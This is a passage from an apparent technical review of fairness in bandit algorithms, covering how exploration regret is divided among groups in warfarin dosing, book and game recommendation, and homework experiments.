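Baek and Farias's conclusion assumes that one driver's use of a bridge does not keep another driver off it. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Regret Frontiers and Externality Scheduling in Centralized Serial-Dictatorship Bandits*, drop this assumption. In their model, a platform assigns each worker a shift in each round, no two workers get the same shift, and senior workers have priority. To learn how well a shift suits one worker, the platform may have to take it away from someone else, and the resulting loss persists on the log T scale.

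In one of their examples, three workers each have a different favourite shift. The platform must try the most senior worker on the second worker's shift about 200 × log T times to confirm that the match is wrong. If it moves the second worker to their worst shift each time, that worker's total regret is about 222 × log T. The usual formula for learning alone gives about 22 × log T. In this case, the presence of the other workers makes the second worker's regret about ten times larger, no matter how long the platform runs.

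A different schedule avoids this harm and leaves none of the three workers worse off than they would be alone. The platform also has to test the second worker on the third worker's shift, and it can do this while the most senior worker tries the second worker's shift. The second worker's regret then falls to 20 × log T. The third worker's regret rises from about 2 × log T to 202 × log T, because that worker now gets the worst shift during the tests. But the third worker would also have lost 202 × log T alone, because two of the shifts suit them almost equally well and are hard to tell apart.

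## Warfarin dosing: which groups bear the cost of exploration

Doctors prescribe warfarin, a blood thinner, to treat blood clots. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients, and a wrong one can cause severe harm, so exploration would put patients at risk. Baek and Farias use warfarin to study how the burden of exploration falls on different groups.

In their model, the *grouped bandit*, each group has its own probability of arriving in a round and its own set of available arms. An arm has the same mean reward for every group that can use it, so one group's rounds can provide information about arms that another group uses. As in their reply to the two-bridge example, the arms stay fixed while the number of rounds T grows.

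### Two groups with a bad arm in common

Baek and Farias's simplest example has two groups and three arms. Group A can use arms 1 and 2, and group B can use arms 1 and 3. They require only that arm 1 is the worst and arm 3 the best. Suppose the arms' mean rewards are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, each group makes up half of the arrivals, and rewards have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.

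Arm 1 is the wrong choice for both groups, but the algorithm has to try it to find that out. As in the bridge example, the best algorithms need about 2/gap² × log T trials to do so. The gap between group A's two arms is 0.1, so A alone needs 200 log T trials. Each trial adds 0.1 to the regret, for a total of 20 log T. Group B's gap is 0.5, so B alone needs only 8 log T trials. Each adds 0.5, for a total of 4 log T.

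If the groups share data, 200 log T trials are enough for both. Total regret is lowest if A makes all of them, because each trial adds 0.1 to regret if A makes it and 0.5 if B does. A then loses 20 log T, as it would alone, while B's loss falls from 4 log T to zero on the log T scale. Over a million rounds, A loses about 276, and B loses about 55 less than it would alone.

KL-UCB, a standard upper-confidence-bound algorithm, produces this division even though its selection rule does not use group membership. With normal noise, an arm's confidence width in round t, after N trials, is about √(2 log t / N). Members of A try arm 1 whenever its score, the estimate plus this width, exceeds about 0.5. Each trial narrows the width, so the score stays near 0.5 and almost never reaches 0.9, where members of B would try the arm. If A stopped trying it, the width would have to grow from 0.1 to 0.5 before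 members of B started. That requires log t to grow 25-fold, which would not happen until round t²⁵.

Baek and Farias simulated the example with means of 0, 0.5 and 0.7 for 3,000 rounds and averaged 500 runs. Under KL-UCB, group B's regret hardly grew after the first 200 rounds, while group A's kept rising.

Economists call someone in B's position a *free rider*. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* shows that if two people face the same arms and have no relevant differences, a free rider can achieve constant regret just by counting how often the other person, who uses UCB, picks each arm. The free rider doesn't need to see any rewards, because a good learner eventually picks the best arm most often.

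### A fair split from bargaining theory

Baek and Farias define a fairer division by treating the groups as parties to a bargain. A group's *utility gain* is the regret it would have had learning alone minus its regret in the shared system, divided by log T as T grows. Learning alone is the *disagreement point*, the outcome each group gets if they reach no agreement.

The mathematician John Nash proved in 1950 that only one rule for choosing an agreement satisfies four axioms:

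1. *Pareto optimality*: no other agreement makes one party better off without making another worse off.
2. *Symmetry*: parties in interchangeable positions gain equally.
3. *Invariance to scale*: changing the unit or zero point of one party's utility does not change the agreement.
4. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: removing options that the parties would not have chosen does not change the agreement.

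Nash's rule picks the agreement with the largest product of gains, or equivalently the largest sum of their logarithms. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so if any group gains nothing, the agreement gets the lowest possible score, however much the others gain. In the example, the policy with the lowest total regret gives A a gain of 0 and B a gain of 4, so it scores minus infinity.

Let B make x log T of the 200 log T trials. A gains 0.1x, and B gains 4 − 0.5x. The product of the two gains is largest at x = 4. This table compares the Nash split with other divisions, in multiples of log T.

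| | A's regret | B's regret | Total regret | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group alone | 20 | 4 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest total regret | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 4 |
| Nash split | 19.6 | 2 | 21.6 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Equal gains | 19.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Equal regrets | 16.7 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 3.3 | −12.7 |

Under the Nash split, B makes only 2% of the trials and total regret rises by 8%. A could gain at most 0.8, and B at most 4, without leaving the other group worse off than it would be alone. The split gives each group half of its maximum, so B gives up 2 so that A can save 0.4. Because of the third axiom, the rule does not compare these two amounts in a common unit.

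### When the lowest total regret leaves a group with no gain

Baek and Farias prove that if exactly one group has the lowest best-arm reward, every regret-optimal policy gives that group a gain of zero, as in the example. A policy is regret-optimal if its regret divided by log T has the lowest achievable limit on every problem in the model. The comparison excludes policies that do well on some problems by doing very badly on others. KL-UCB is regret-optimal, so the theorem covers it.

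The proof considers the group with the lowest best-arm reward. The gap between its best arm and any inferior arm it shares is smaller than the other groups' gaps, so each trial of that arm adds less regret in this group than in any other. The smaller gap also means this group needs the most trials to rule the arm out. A policy that minimises total regret therefore gives this group every trial it would have needed alone.

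The theorem assumes that each group has a fixed set of arms, that no two arms have the same mean and that users have no features. It does not cover LinUCB with contexts, and Baek and Farias left the question of whether that algorithm is fair in this sense to future work.

A score of minus infinity does not always mean that a fairer policy exists. Suppose arm 1 were A's best arm instead of its worst. A would use it anyway, so B could learn about it without A losing any reward. But B cannot use A's inferior arm, so no policy could help A in return, and every policy would score minus infinity. All groups can gain together only if each has an inferior arm that some other group can also use.

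The score also depends on how the analyst draws the groups. Suppose the analyst splits A into two equal groups, say men and women, with the same two arms. KL-UCB still makes 200 log T trials of arm 1, but each half of A now makes 100 log T of them. Each half loses 10 log T, compared with the 20 log T it would lose alone, so each half gains 10 log T and B gains 4 log T. Nobody's treatment has changed, but the score rises from minus infinity to the best possible, because the Nash split for these three groups also assigns no trials to B.

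### How PF-UCB and PF-OAM share exploration

Baek and Farias designed an algorithm, PF-UCB (for "proportionally fair"), that reaches the highest possible Nash score on every problem in the model without user features. In each round, it takes these steps:

1. From the current estimates, compute each group's fair share of the trials of every arm that is not the best for any group.
2. For each group, find the available arm with the highest upper confidence bound. Together, these are the arms worth testing.
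3. If the arriving group can use one of these arms and has not exceeded its share of that arm's trials, choose it.
4. Otherwise, choose the arm with the highest estimate for the arriving group.

In the long run, PF-UCB tests each inferior arm about as often as KL-UCB does but changes who receives the tests. In the simulation, PF-UCB's total regret after 3,000 rounds was 4.7% higher than KL-UCB's. The limiting formulas give an increase of about 10% for the same arm means, so the percentage gap would probably grow in a longer run.

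PF-UCB sometimes gives members of B an arm that is clearly worse for them. In the example, arm 1's score is near 0.5 when A still needs to test it, far below the 0.9 that B gets from arm 3. If B tries arm 1 again, only A benefits. This would be hard to defend in a clinical trial, where doctors normally compare treatments only while they are uncertain which is better for the patient.

PF-OAM extends the method to linear contextual bandits with a finite number of contexts, building on OAM ("optimal allocation matching"), a regret-optimal algorithm for these problems. Like LinUCB, it uses xᵀA⁻¹x to measure how uncertain an arm's reward is. It stops exploring once every inferior arm's confidence width, with α of about √(2 log T), is smaller than the arm's estimated shortfall. Until then, it calculates how often each group should try each arm in each context and chooses an arm that is behind its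 target. If no arm is behind, it chooses the one that appears best.

Baek and Farias prove that PF-OAM also reaches the highest Nash score, but only if the optimal allocation is unique and finite and changes continuously with the arms' shortfalls. The earlier conference version of their paper proposed a similar algorithm without a proof.

### The price of fairness

The *price of fairness* is the share of the groups' total gain that the Nash solution gives up. In the example, total gain falls from 4 to 2.4, so the price is 40% even though total regret rises by only 8%. For G groups without user features, Baek and Farias prove that

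price of fairness ≤ 1 − r(2√G − 1)/G

Each group has a maximum amount it could gain without leaving any other group worse off than it would be alone, and r is the smallest of these amounts divided by the largest. In the example, r is 0.8/4 = 0.2, and the bound is 82%. A tighter bound of 50% applies when every arm is available either to all groups or to only one, as in the example.

If all groups have the same maximum gain, r is 1 and the general bound on the price of fairness is 18% for three groups but 74% for fifty. The actual price depends on which arms the groups share, though Baek and Farias describe it as small. They generated random problems with ten arms, each available to each group with probability one half. The median price was 7.3% with three groups and 1.5% with fifty. In a second set of problems, one group could use every arm, and each of the others could use only a common arm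 and one of its own. The median was then 33% with three groups and 52% with fifty, and one in twenty of the fifty-group problems had a price above 92%.

### The warfarin calculation

For the warfarin study, Baek and Farias used records of 5,700 patients from 21 research groups in nine countries, published by PharmGKB, a database on how genes affect responses to drugs. Doctors had found each patient's right dose by trial and error, so the records show which arm would have been best for that patient, which most bandit data does not.

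The three arms are a low dose (under 3 mg a day), a medium dose (3 to 7 mg) and a high dose (over 7 mg). The reward is 1 if the patient's correct dose lies in the chosen range and 0 otherwise. Choosing the high dose for a patient who needs a low one therefore earns the same reward, 0, as choosing the medium dose.

The context has five features: age, weight, whether the patient takes the drug amiodarone, and the patient's variants of CYP2C9 and VKORC1, two genes that affect the right dose. Baek and Farias reduced each feature to two values, which left 21 combinations among the patients. They fitted a linear regression for each dose and treated its predictions as the true expected rewards.

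The study used the fitted coefficients to calculate each group's regret in the limit of many patients. It did this for three cases: each group learning alone, the lowest total regret (which OAM approaches) and the Nash solution (which PF-OAM approaches). Because it did not run a learning algorithm on these data, it does not show how LinUCB would divide regret among the groups.

Baek and Farias grouped the patients by age and, separately, by race. They label the three racial groups A, B and C, which make up 31.9%, 9.3% and 58.8% of patients, but do not identify them. Group C is probably White patients, who made up 57% of the 4,798 people that *Comparison of Nine Statistical Model Based Warfarin Pharmacogenetic Dosing Algorithms* analysed from the same research consortium. The table gives regret in multiples of log T.

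| | Race A | Race B | Race C | All races | Under 70 | 70 and over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group alone | 25.6 | 74.8 | 78.6 | 179.1 | 164.7 | 78.0 | 242.8 |
| Lowest total regret | 1.9 | 5.6 | 71.1 | 78.6 | 151.6 | 23.2 | 174.8 |
| Nash solution | 0.0 | 25.4 | 54.0 | 79.4 | 149.3 | 29.3 | 178.7 |

Sharing data across races cuts total regret by more than half. Under the policy with the lowest total regret, races A and B each have over 90% less regret than if they learned only from their own data, while race C has only about 10% less and bears 90% of the remaining regret. Race is not in the context, so this policy treats patients with the same five features alike, whatever their race. Baek and Farias therefore divided the regret of each context among the races in proportion to their number of patients in it. C bears most of the regret because most patients in most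 contexts belong to C.

The Nash solution moves regret from C to B and increases the total by only 1%. For the age groups, it moves a little regret from the younger patients to the older ones and increases the total by 2.2%. Age is part of the context, so the two age groups never share a context and have less to learn from each other. (The text of the study names B and the older patients as the groups that benefit from the Nash solution, but its own table shows that C and the younger patients do.)

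Every group gains something in both lowest-regret solutions, so neither scores minus infinity. The division in the data is uneven, but not as extreme as the one in the theorem.

### Group totals and individual patients

The table gives each group's total regret, but the groups differ greatly in size. Under the solution with the lowest regret overall, the average patient in B loses half as much as the average patient in C. Under the Nash solution, the average patient in B loses three times as much as the average patient in C. The smallest group, with 9% of patients, then bears 32% of the overall regret, up from 7%.

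The Nash solution exposes patients in B to more risk than patients in C because B would do so badly alone. B's patients have nearly as many different contexts as C's, so the algorithm has almost as much to learn about B, but from far fewer patients. Without sharing, the average patient in B would lose six times as much as the average patient in C. B gains a great deal from the Nash solution, but a patient in B could still reasonably ask why the fair policy exposes them to more risk.

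This policy also has to use race. A patient in B may receive an exploratory dose when a patient in C with the same five features would not. *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* (2026) notes that group fairness criteria do not generally give individuals with similar contexts similar chances of receiving each action.

The limiting formulas are also unreliable for a trial of this size. For 5,700 patients, they imply that group B alone would lose 74.8 × log 5,700, or about 647. But B has only about 530 patients, and none can lose much more than 1. The formulas exaggerate the regret because they assume noise with a standard deviation of 1, twice the largest standard deviation that a reward of 0 or 1 can have. The comparison between groups may be more reliable than the amounts, but it also applies only to much larger trials.

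The calculation may also overstate how useful data from one race is for dosing another, because it assumes that patients with the same five features have the same expected reward from each dose, whatever their race. *Ethnic Diversity and Warfarin Pharmacogenomics* warns that dosing algorithms that work well in one population may perform poorly in another, because the relevant genetic variants differ in frequency. If variants outside the five features matter, data from C would help B less than the calculation suggests.

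### Whether a group with no gain has a complaint

In the two-group example, A's regret is 20 log T whether or not it shares its data, so one can argue that the policy with the lowest total regret does A no harm. B benefits from information that A had to produce anyway, and making B try a bad arm adds five times as much regret for B as it removes for A. Baek and Farias write that whether such a policy is undesirable depends on the application.

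The best argument for group A is that its members take all the risks that make the shared system valuable. If A could withdraw, it would have good reason to demand something in return for staying. This argument suits hospitals or companies that decide whether to pool their data, but it is weaker for patients of one race, who never negotiate as a group and could not set up a separate dosing service.

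The objection may also fail once users have features. Without features, a regret-optimal policy never leaves a group worse off than it would be alone. Baek and Farias could not rule out this harm for linear contextual bandits, and their bound on the price of fairness in that setting assumes that it does not happen. A group made worse off by sharing would have a much stronger complaint than one that gained nothing.

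Blanchard and Goyal minimise the largest regret of any group, without using a baseline such as what each group would lose by learning alone. In the example, minimising it exactly would make each group lose 16.7 log T. B would then lose four times as much as it would alone, and total regret would be higher than if the groups had never shared data. This rule protects whichever group loses most, but it can make another group want to leave.

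Their algorithm, Col-UCB, does cap each group's estimated loss from testing uncertain arms. In every round, it spreads the tests as widely as it can within that cap. The cap shrinks as data accumulate, so a group for which the uncertain arms are clearly bad tests them less. Col-UCB's guarantees hold for any number of rounds, whereas those of PF-UCB and PF-OAM hold only as the number of rounds tends to infinity.

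*Signed Exposure* (2026) studies systems that decide who receives attention when attention can be a burden. Exploration adds to the burden on people whose responses are uncertain, because the system contacts them to learn how they respond. The paper's algorithm estimates how to divide contacts so that the groups' burdens are equal, then explores within each group's allocation. It also reserves a shrinking share of each group's contacts for random choices, so it keeps learning about everyone.

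Other recent work ignores groups and treats the user in each round as a separate party. Under Nash's rule, the aim is then to maximise the geometric mean of the users' expected rewards. *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (2025) finds that a UCB algorithm with an initial phase of uniform exploration does nearly as well as possible by this measure. A UCB algorithm can therefore score well under Nash's rule when the parties are individual users, although KL-UCB gets the worst possible score when the parties are the two groups in the example.

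Stricter fairness measures give more weight to the users who receive the worst arms. *Price of Fairness in Bandits* (2026) sets this weight with a parameter q, where a higher q means more concern for the worst-served users. It proves that with k arms, T rounds and q above 1, the unavoidable average regret rises from order √(k/T) to at least order √(k^q/T). With ten arms and q = 2, an algorithm would need about ten times as many rounds for the same guarantee. If only the worst-served user counts, no algorithm can make the regret vanish, because some user has to be the first to receive a bad arm.

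## Education experiments and book clubs: which user characteristics the algorithm sees

The warfarin calculation used five features of each patient. An algorithm that sees fewer features may be unable to tell apart users who need different arms, while one that sees more has to learn the effect of each feature from the same number of users. In both cases, most of the loss can fall on a small group. Researchers have studied the problem of too few features with recommendations of books and board games, and the problem of too many with online homework.

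### One choice for everyone

Ling and Ziani study a platform that shows each arriving user a *slate*, a set of K items, and observes how much the user values each one. They prove that group-blind policies, meaning policies that use no information about the arriving user, can have linear regret. The student-video model without gender would not be group-blind in this sense, because it still received many other features.

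If a policy's choice cannot depend on who has arrived, the expected value of any item it shows is that item's average value across the population. Its expected reward per round therefore cannot exceed that of the slate with the highest population average. If some group would do better with a different slate, a policy that sees group membership could get a higher expected reward by showing that slate to the group and the slate with the best average to everyone else. The group-blind policy falls short by at least this difference in every round, however well it has learned the population averages.

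For example, suppose a platform shows one item at a time, and two thirds of users value item A at 1 and item B at 0, while the other third value them the other way round. The best group-blind policy always shows A, which gives the majority 1 and the minority 0, an average of 0.67. A policy that used group membership would earn 1 from everyone, so the group-blind policy's regret is a third per round, or 100,000 after 300,000 rounds, all of it borne by the minority.

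The best attainable reward is 1 for both groups, so the whole gap comes from what the platform does not know about its users. A group-blind platform could close the gap by tossing a coin each time, which would give both groups an average of 0.5. The minority would gain as much per person as the majority lost, but the majority is twice as large, so the overall average would fall from 0.67 to 0.5.

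Longer slates do not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose the platform shows two items and each group has two favourites. Ling and Ziani add up the values of all the items in a slate, so a slate of two majority favourites is worth 1.33 on average, while a slate with one favourite from each group is worth 1. Maximising this sum still leaves the minority with nothing, even though the mixed slate would give every user something they like. If one good book is enough for a reader, the sum is a poor measure of how well the platform serves its users.

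### Users who belong to several groups

If the groups do not overlap, the platform can simply run a separate learner for each one. But a reader may belong to both a science fiction club and a history club. Eight clubs allow 2⁸ = 256 combinations of membership, which Ling and Ziani call *intersections*. They compare three algorithms that see a user's memberships. Each scores items by an average of past ratings plus a confidence width, but they keep different averages:

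- *Intersection-Fitting UCB* keeps separate averages for every intersection. Ratings from readers who belong only to the history club do not affect recommendations for readers who belong to both clubs.
- *Inner-Outer UCB* keeps one set of averages per club and one for all users. Each of the arriving reader's clubs proposes a slate, as does the set for all users, and the algorithm shows the slate with the highest average score.
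- *Group-Item UCB* keeps the same sets of averages but scores each item by the highest score it gets in any of them. One slate can therefore combine a history book recommended by one club with a novel recommended by another.

After each round, the last two algorithms update only the averages that determined the choice. The two algorithms are identical when the platform shows one item at a time.

With eight clubs and 15 books, the two pooling algorithms need 135 averages, while Intersection-Fitting may need up to 3,840. Only Intersection-Fitting has a guarantee, which is sublinear regret for every intersection and every group, but the bound for a group grows with the square root of the number of intersections within it. With eight clubs, each can contain 128 intersections, which makes its bound about 11 times as large as that of an undivided club.

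### Book clubs and board games

Ling and Ziani tested the algorithms in two simulations. The first uses membership patterns from eight real book clubs on the website Goodreads, but with artificial preferences. Each book is a mixture of genres, and a reader's taste is the average of the tastes assigned to their clubs. This simulation ran for 200,000 rounds.

The second simulation uses ratings from BoardGameGeek, a board game website. It assigns players to nine themes according to the games they have rated. The average rating that real players in an intersection of themes gave a game determines how much simulated players in that intersection like it. Preferences in an intersection can therefore differ completely from those in the individual themes. These runs lasted 2 to 10 million rounds.

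The main catalogues contain 15 items each. The table gives the average final regret of an intersection over five runs. The figures for the two websites cannot be compared with each other because the rating scales and numbers of rounds differ.

| | Goodreads, 1 book | Goodreads, 5 books | BoardGameGeek, 1 game | BoardGameGeek, 5 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-blind UCB | 728 | 2,250 | 89,014 | 212,756 |
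| Intersection-Fitting | 514 | 615 | 36,948 | 33,921 |
| Inner-Outer | 44 | 1,097 | 61,128 | 79,981 |
| Group-Item | 44 | 13 | 61,128 | 74,248 |

On Goodreads, Group-Item UCB did best, with almost no regret. Inner-Outer UCB did equally well when showing one book but worse than Intersection-Fitting when showing five, probably because it has to take all five from one club. On BoardGameGeek, Intersection-Fitting did best. With a larger catalogue of 72 games, shown one at a time, the pooling algorithms had slightly more regret than the group-blind one (317,283 compared with 306,411).

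The Goodreads result depends on an assumption that favours pooling. The simulation gives someone in two clubs the average of the clubs' tastes, so what the algorithm learns about each club helps it predict that person's tastes. The simulation does not test whether real readers' tastes combine this way.

Several features of the BoardGameGeek simulation favour Intersection-Fitting. Ling and Ziani removed games that nearly everyone liked, to make personalisation matter more. The runs were also at least ten times as long, which gave the algorithm more time to learn about each intersection separately. Some of the differences between intersections may also be noise, because the simulation treats the average rating in an intersection as its true preference even if only a few players rated the game. Ratings run from 1 to 10, and if individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, an average of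 four has a standard error of 0.75.

### How pooled averages mislead

A pooled average depends on which members of a group received an item. Suppose half of a club would rate a book 0.9 and the other half 0.3, so the club's true average is 0.6. If the algorithm has shown the book to 90 members of the first half and 10 of the second, the recorded average is 0.84. The book then looks better for the club than one that every member would rate 0.7. More data will not correct this error if the algorithm keeps showing the book mainly to the first half.

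Pooling can fail even if the group's average is accurate. Ling and Ziani construct a case with two groups, A and B, and two items, x and y, whose values never vary.

| | Share of users | Value of x | Value of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in A | 80% | 1 | 0 |
| In both A and B | 10% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Only in B | 10% | 0 | 0.6 |

For group A as a whole, x has an average value of 8/9, or about 0.89. When a user in both groups arrives, the algorithm compares A's average for x with averages for y that can never exceed 0.6, so it shows x, which is worth nothing to this user. The zero lowers A's average for x, but users who belong only to A arrive eight times as often and keep raising it. The algorithm almost never shows y to users in both groups, however long it runs.

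Group B makes up 20% of users, and showing y to all of them would earn an average of 0.11 per round, counting every round in the system. The pooling algorithms earn at most 0.06 per round from B in the long run, so B's regret grows by at least 0.05 per round, or 0.25 per arrival from B. Intersection-Fitting avoids this problem because it keeps a separate average for users who belong to both groups, and their average reward from x is zero.

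### Why small groups learn slowly

Separate averages solve the problem of misleading pooled data, but a small group then has to produce its own data. Ling and Ziani prove a limit on how fast any algorithm can learn about a group. If a group makes up a share α of T arrivals and item values lie between 0 and 1, then for every algorithm there is a case in which the group's regret is at least

√(αT) / (16e)

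where e is about 2.718. As in the two-bridge example, the proof compares two possible worlds that are too similar to tell apart reliably. They differ only in whether this group values one item slightly more or slightly less than an alternative, by about 1/√(αT). Ratings from other users are the same in both worlds, so only the group's own αT arrivals provide evidence. Mistakes of that size over αT rounds add up to regret of order √(αT).

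A larger group therefore has a higher bound on total regret but a lower bound per member. After 200,000 rounds, a group with 5% of arrivals has had 10,000 rounds and has a total regret bound of 2.3, while a group with 95% has had 190,000 rounds and has a bound of 10.0. Dividing by the number of arrivals gives 0.00023 for the small group and 0.000053 for the large one, so the small group's bound per member is about 4.4 times as high. This ratio is √(95/5) for any number of rounds. To reach the bound per member that the large group has after 200,000 rounds, the small group would need the whole system to run for 19 times as many rounds.

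These amounts are tiny, and a lower bound for the worst case does not predict what a real group will lose. But the main term in Intersection-Fitting's upper bound also grows with √(αT), so for two groups that each form a single intersection, the guarantee is also about 4.4 times weaker per member for the 5% group. The disadvantage disappears only if the small group's preferences are related to other users' and the algorithm can use that relationship.

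### Characteristics that do not matter

The same shortage of data arises when an algorithm considers features that don't affect the best choice. *Getting too personal(ized)* (Li, Yee and colleagues, 2023) reports simulations from 2020 of bandits that choose between two versions of an educational technology, such as a worked example and a hint. The reward is 1 if the student succeeds, for instance by finishing the homework, and 0 otherwise.

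The researchers compared two forms of Thompson sampling, the random-draw method also used in the German quiz game. The non-contextual form estimates one success rate per version for all students. The contextual form uses logistic regression to estimate how each student characteristic changes the success rate. The algorithms had access to between one and ten yes-or-no characteristics, at most one of which affected success. The researchers ran each simulation 1,000 times, with 50, 250 or 1,000 students.

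The table gives the success rates of the two versions in three scenarios. For the second scenario, it shows one of the four variants the researchers tested.

| | Without the characteristic: version 1, version 2 | With the characteristic: version 1, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Characteristic has no effect | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| Same version is best for everyone | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.8 |
| Best version differs | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.4 |

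The contextual algorithm did better only in the third scenario. In the second, the characteristic predicts how well a student will do, but version 2 is best whatever the characteristic's value, so better predictions do not improve the choice of version. In the first two scenarios, the share of the first 250 students who got the better version was 5 to 6 percentage points higher with the non-contextual algorithm, after controlling for the number of characteristics.

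When the characteristics had no effect, each additional one the algorithm saw reduced the share of students who got the better version by about 1.4 percentage points. At that rate, going from one characteristic to ten would give about 30 more students out of 250 the worse version. Because the versions' success rates differ by 0.2, about six more students would fail. The contextual algorithm's average success rate for the last 50 of 1,000 students was about the same as the non-contextual algorithm's average for all 1,000.

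In the third scenario, half the students need one version and half need the other, so the non-contextual algorithm cannot choose correctly more than half the time on average. With one characteristic, the contextual algorithm chose correctly for 61% of the first 50 students and 88% of the last 50 out of 250. With ten characteristics, nine of them useless, these figures fell to 53% and 68%. Including the useful characteristic was still better than leaving it out, but a class of 50 students would hardly have benefited.

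Using ten characteristics requires a lot of data because the contextual algorithm learns a separate weight for each value of each characteristic under each version, or 40 weights in addition to the intercepts. Intersection-Fitting would need to estimate 2,048 averages for the same students because it treats every combination of characteristics separately. The contextual algorithm's regression needs less data, but it assumes that the effects of different characteristics add up inside the logistic formula.

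Irrelevant characteristics also led the algorithm to treat similar students differently. Li, Yee and colleagues compared students who shared the one relevant characteristic but differed in others. With two characteristics, the largest difference in their chances of getting a given version averaged 10 to 16 percentage points after 250 students. With ten, it averaged 64 to 87 points. Part of this increase arises because ten characteristics produce 512 profiles that share the relevant one, and the largest difference among 512 profiles will usually exceed the difference between two. Most of those profiles would never appear in a class of 250. Even so, two students equally likely to succeed under each version could have very different chances of getting a given version.

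### Students with uncommon characteristics

The researchers then varied how common the relevant characteristic was, from 10% to 50% of students. If 10% have it and they do best with a different version from everyone else, version 2 succeeds with 58% of all students and version 1 with 42%. The non-contextual algorithm therefore learns to use version 2, the wrong choice for the minority. Across 250 students, minority students got the version that suited them only 15% of the time.

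The contextual algorithm raised this to 57% when it was given only the relevant characteristic. With four irrelevant characteristics added, the figure fell to just under half, about the same as chance. A 10% minority is only about 25 of 250 students, so the algorithm has very little evidence to separate the relevant characteristic from the others.

Both groups would succeed 60% of the time with their best version, so the difference between them comes entirely from regret. Under the non-contextual algorithm, majority students succeed about 57% of the time and minority students about 43%. The contextual algorithm raises the minority's rate to about 51% when it sees one characteristic and about 50% when it sees five.

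When the same version was best for everyone, the non-contextual algorithm served minority and majority students equally well, whatever the size of the minority. The contextual algorithm served a small minority worse than the majority, because it had to learn separately that version 2 was also best for them. Including a characteristic can therefore harm the students it was meant to help. In these simulations, however, omitting a relevant characteristic harmed a small minority much more than adding useless ones. The omission lowered the share of correct choices for the minority by 42 percentage points, while adding four useless characteristics lowered it by 8.5 points in the same scenario and by about half as much in the others.

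Shaikh, Modiri and colleagues (2019), in *Balancing Student Success and Inferring Personalized Effects in Dynamic Experiments*, added randomised trials to the comparison. In their simulations, contextual bandits improved outcomes for every subgroup of students. Non-contextual bandits could help one subgroup, such as students with high prior knowledge, while hurting another. The figures for the 10% minority show how this can happen. A trial that assigns the two versions with equal probability gives half of the minority the right one, so their success rate is 50%. Under the non-contextual algorithm, it falls to 43%.

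Trials still have an advantage for research. Shaikh, Modiri and colleagues found that both kinds of bandit produce biased estimates of how well each version works, because earlier students' results affect which version later students get. But data from the contextual bandit were nearly as good as trial data for working out which version to give to which students. Prihar and colleagues (2023) later proposed a contextual bandit, Dynamic Linear ε-Greedy, designed to personalise while providing valid evidence on whether the best version differs between students. On the learning platform ASSISTments, it increased learning slightly compared with a randomised trial.

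### Replaying real homework experiments

Li, Yee and colleagues also used data from two earlier experiments on ASSISTments, mostly with middle school mathematics students. Each experiment had randomly assigned students to a control or experimental version of a homework assignment. The only characteristic available to the contextual algorithm was the student's quartile for the share of past problems answered correctly.

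To simulate a bandit, the researchers drew students at random from an experiment and let the algorithm choose a version for each one. They then drew an outcome from the real students in the same quartile who had received that version. One measure of success was whether a student completed the homework, and the other was whether they did so in no more than the median number of problems.

The first experiment had 320 students, with 113 in the lowest quartile and 38 in the highest. The quartiles were uneven because their boundaries were also based on students who never made a mistake and so never received either version. The version with the higher average homework completion rate was the worse one for the top quartile. The contextual algorithm raised that quartile's completion rate by about 4.4 percentage points but reduced the overall rate by less than 0.5 percentage points. In a class of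 320, one or two more students in the top quartile would finish, and at most about three fewer in the other quartiles combined.

In this case, the minority that benefited from personalisation were the students with the best past results. The lower quartiles lost a little because the algorithm had to learn about each of them separately. Someone who wanted to help the weakest students first would prefer the non-contextual algorithm here, although it gave the top quartile the wrong version more often.

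When the researchers measured quick completion instead, the contextual algorithm gave every quartile the better version more often than the non-contextual one did. The two versions had nearly the same average success rate, so the non-contextual algorithm could not easily identify the better one. Within three of the four quartiles, however, the difference between versions was large. Using the quartile gave the contextual algorithm more to learn, but most of it was easier to learn. The earlier simulations had not covered this possibility.

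The second experiment had 129 students, spread fairly evenly across the quartiles. The contextual algorithm improved the average result on both measures, and the lowest quartile gained most because the version that was best on average did not suit those students. On the quick-completion measure, the top quartile did slightly worse because the versions differed little for these students. Across the four combinations of experiment and measure, the algorithms' success rates differed by at most 0.075.

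The researchers selected experiments in which the effect of the version seemed to vary between quartiles, so the results do not show how often personalisation helps. Some of that variation may also be chance. With 129 students, four quartiles and two versions, each combination contains about 16 students. If half of them succeed, the difference between versions within a quartile has a standard error of about 0.18. Resampling treats the observed differences as real, so a contextual algorithm gets credit for exploiting differences that might not appear in a new class.

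### How often the best choice differs in practice

A much larger study suggests that, at least for one kind of choice, students rarely need different versions. In *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students*, Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues (2025) studied science courses run by the non-profit CK-12 Foundation. After a wrong answer, the system shows the student a hint, an explanatory paragraph or other help, and the student tries again. Because the system had assigned this help at random, the researchers could directly compare the effects of the different kinds.

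The researchers first looked for the help that worked best on average for each question. In a live test with over 166,000 practice sessions, a policy that gave everyone this help did better than random assignment in all six courses. In biology, the share of correct second attempts rose from 58.5% to 68.3%.

The researchers then used data from 420,000 students to test whether personalising would improve on this. For each of 7,548 forms of help, they trained a model to predict which students would do better with it than with the help that was best on average. The models used student characteristics including ability estimates, response times and past use of the system. Personalisation significantly improved second attempts for three forms of help and students' estimated ability at the end of the session for one. It did not significantly improve the share of successful sessions for any.

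For 8% of the forms of help, the effect on final ability still varied with the student's ability at the time. But personalisation helps only if the best choice differs between students. If a hint raises weaker students' success rate by 20 points and stronger students' by 5, and nothing else works better for either group, both should get the hint. This is the second scenario in the homework simulations, in which the non-contextual algorithm did better.

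Schmucker and colleagues criticise the earlier homework case studies because resampling can produce false discoveries and overstate how often students need different help. In their own study, most of the questions test recall, and students may differ more in how they learn to solve harder problems. The study would probably have missed small benefits, since many forms of help had only hundreds of observations. It also tested characteristics of how students learn and use the system, so it does not show whether the best help differs between, say, native speakers and students still learning English.

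### Adding characteristics as data arrive

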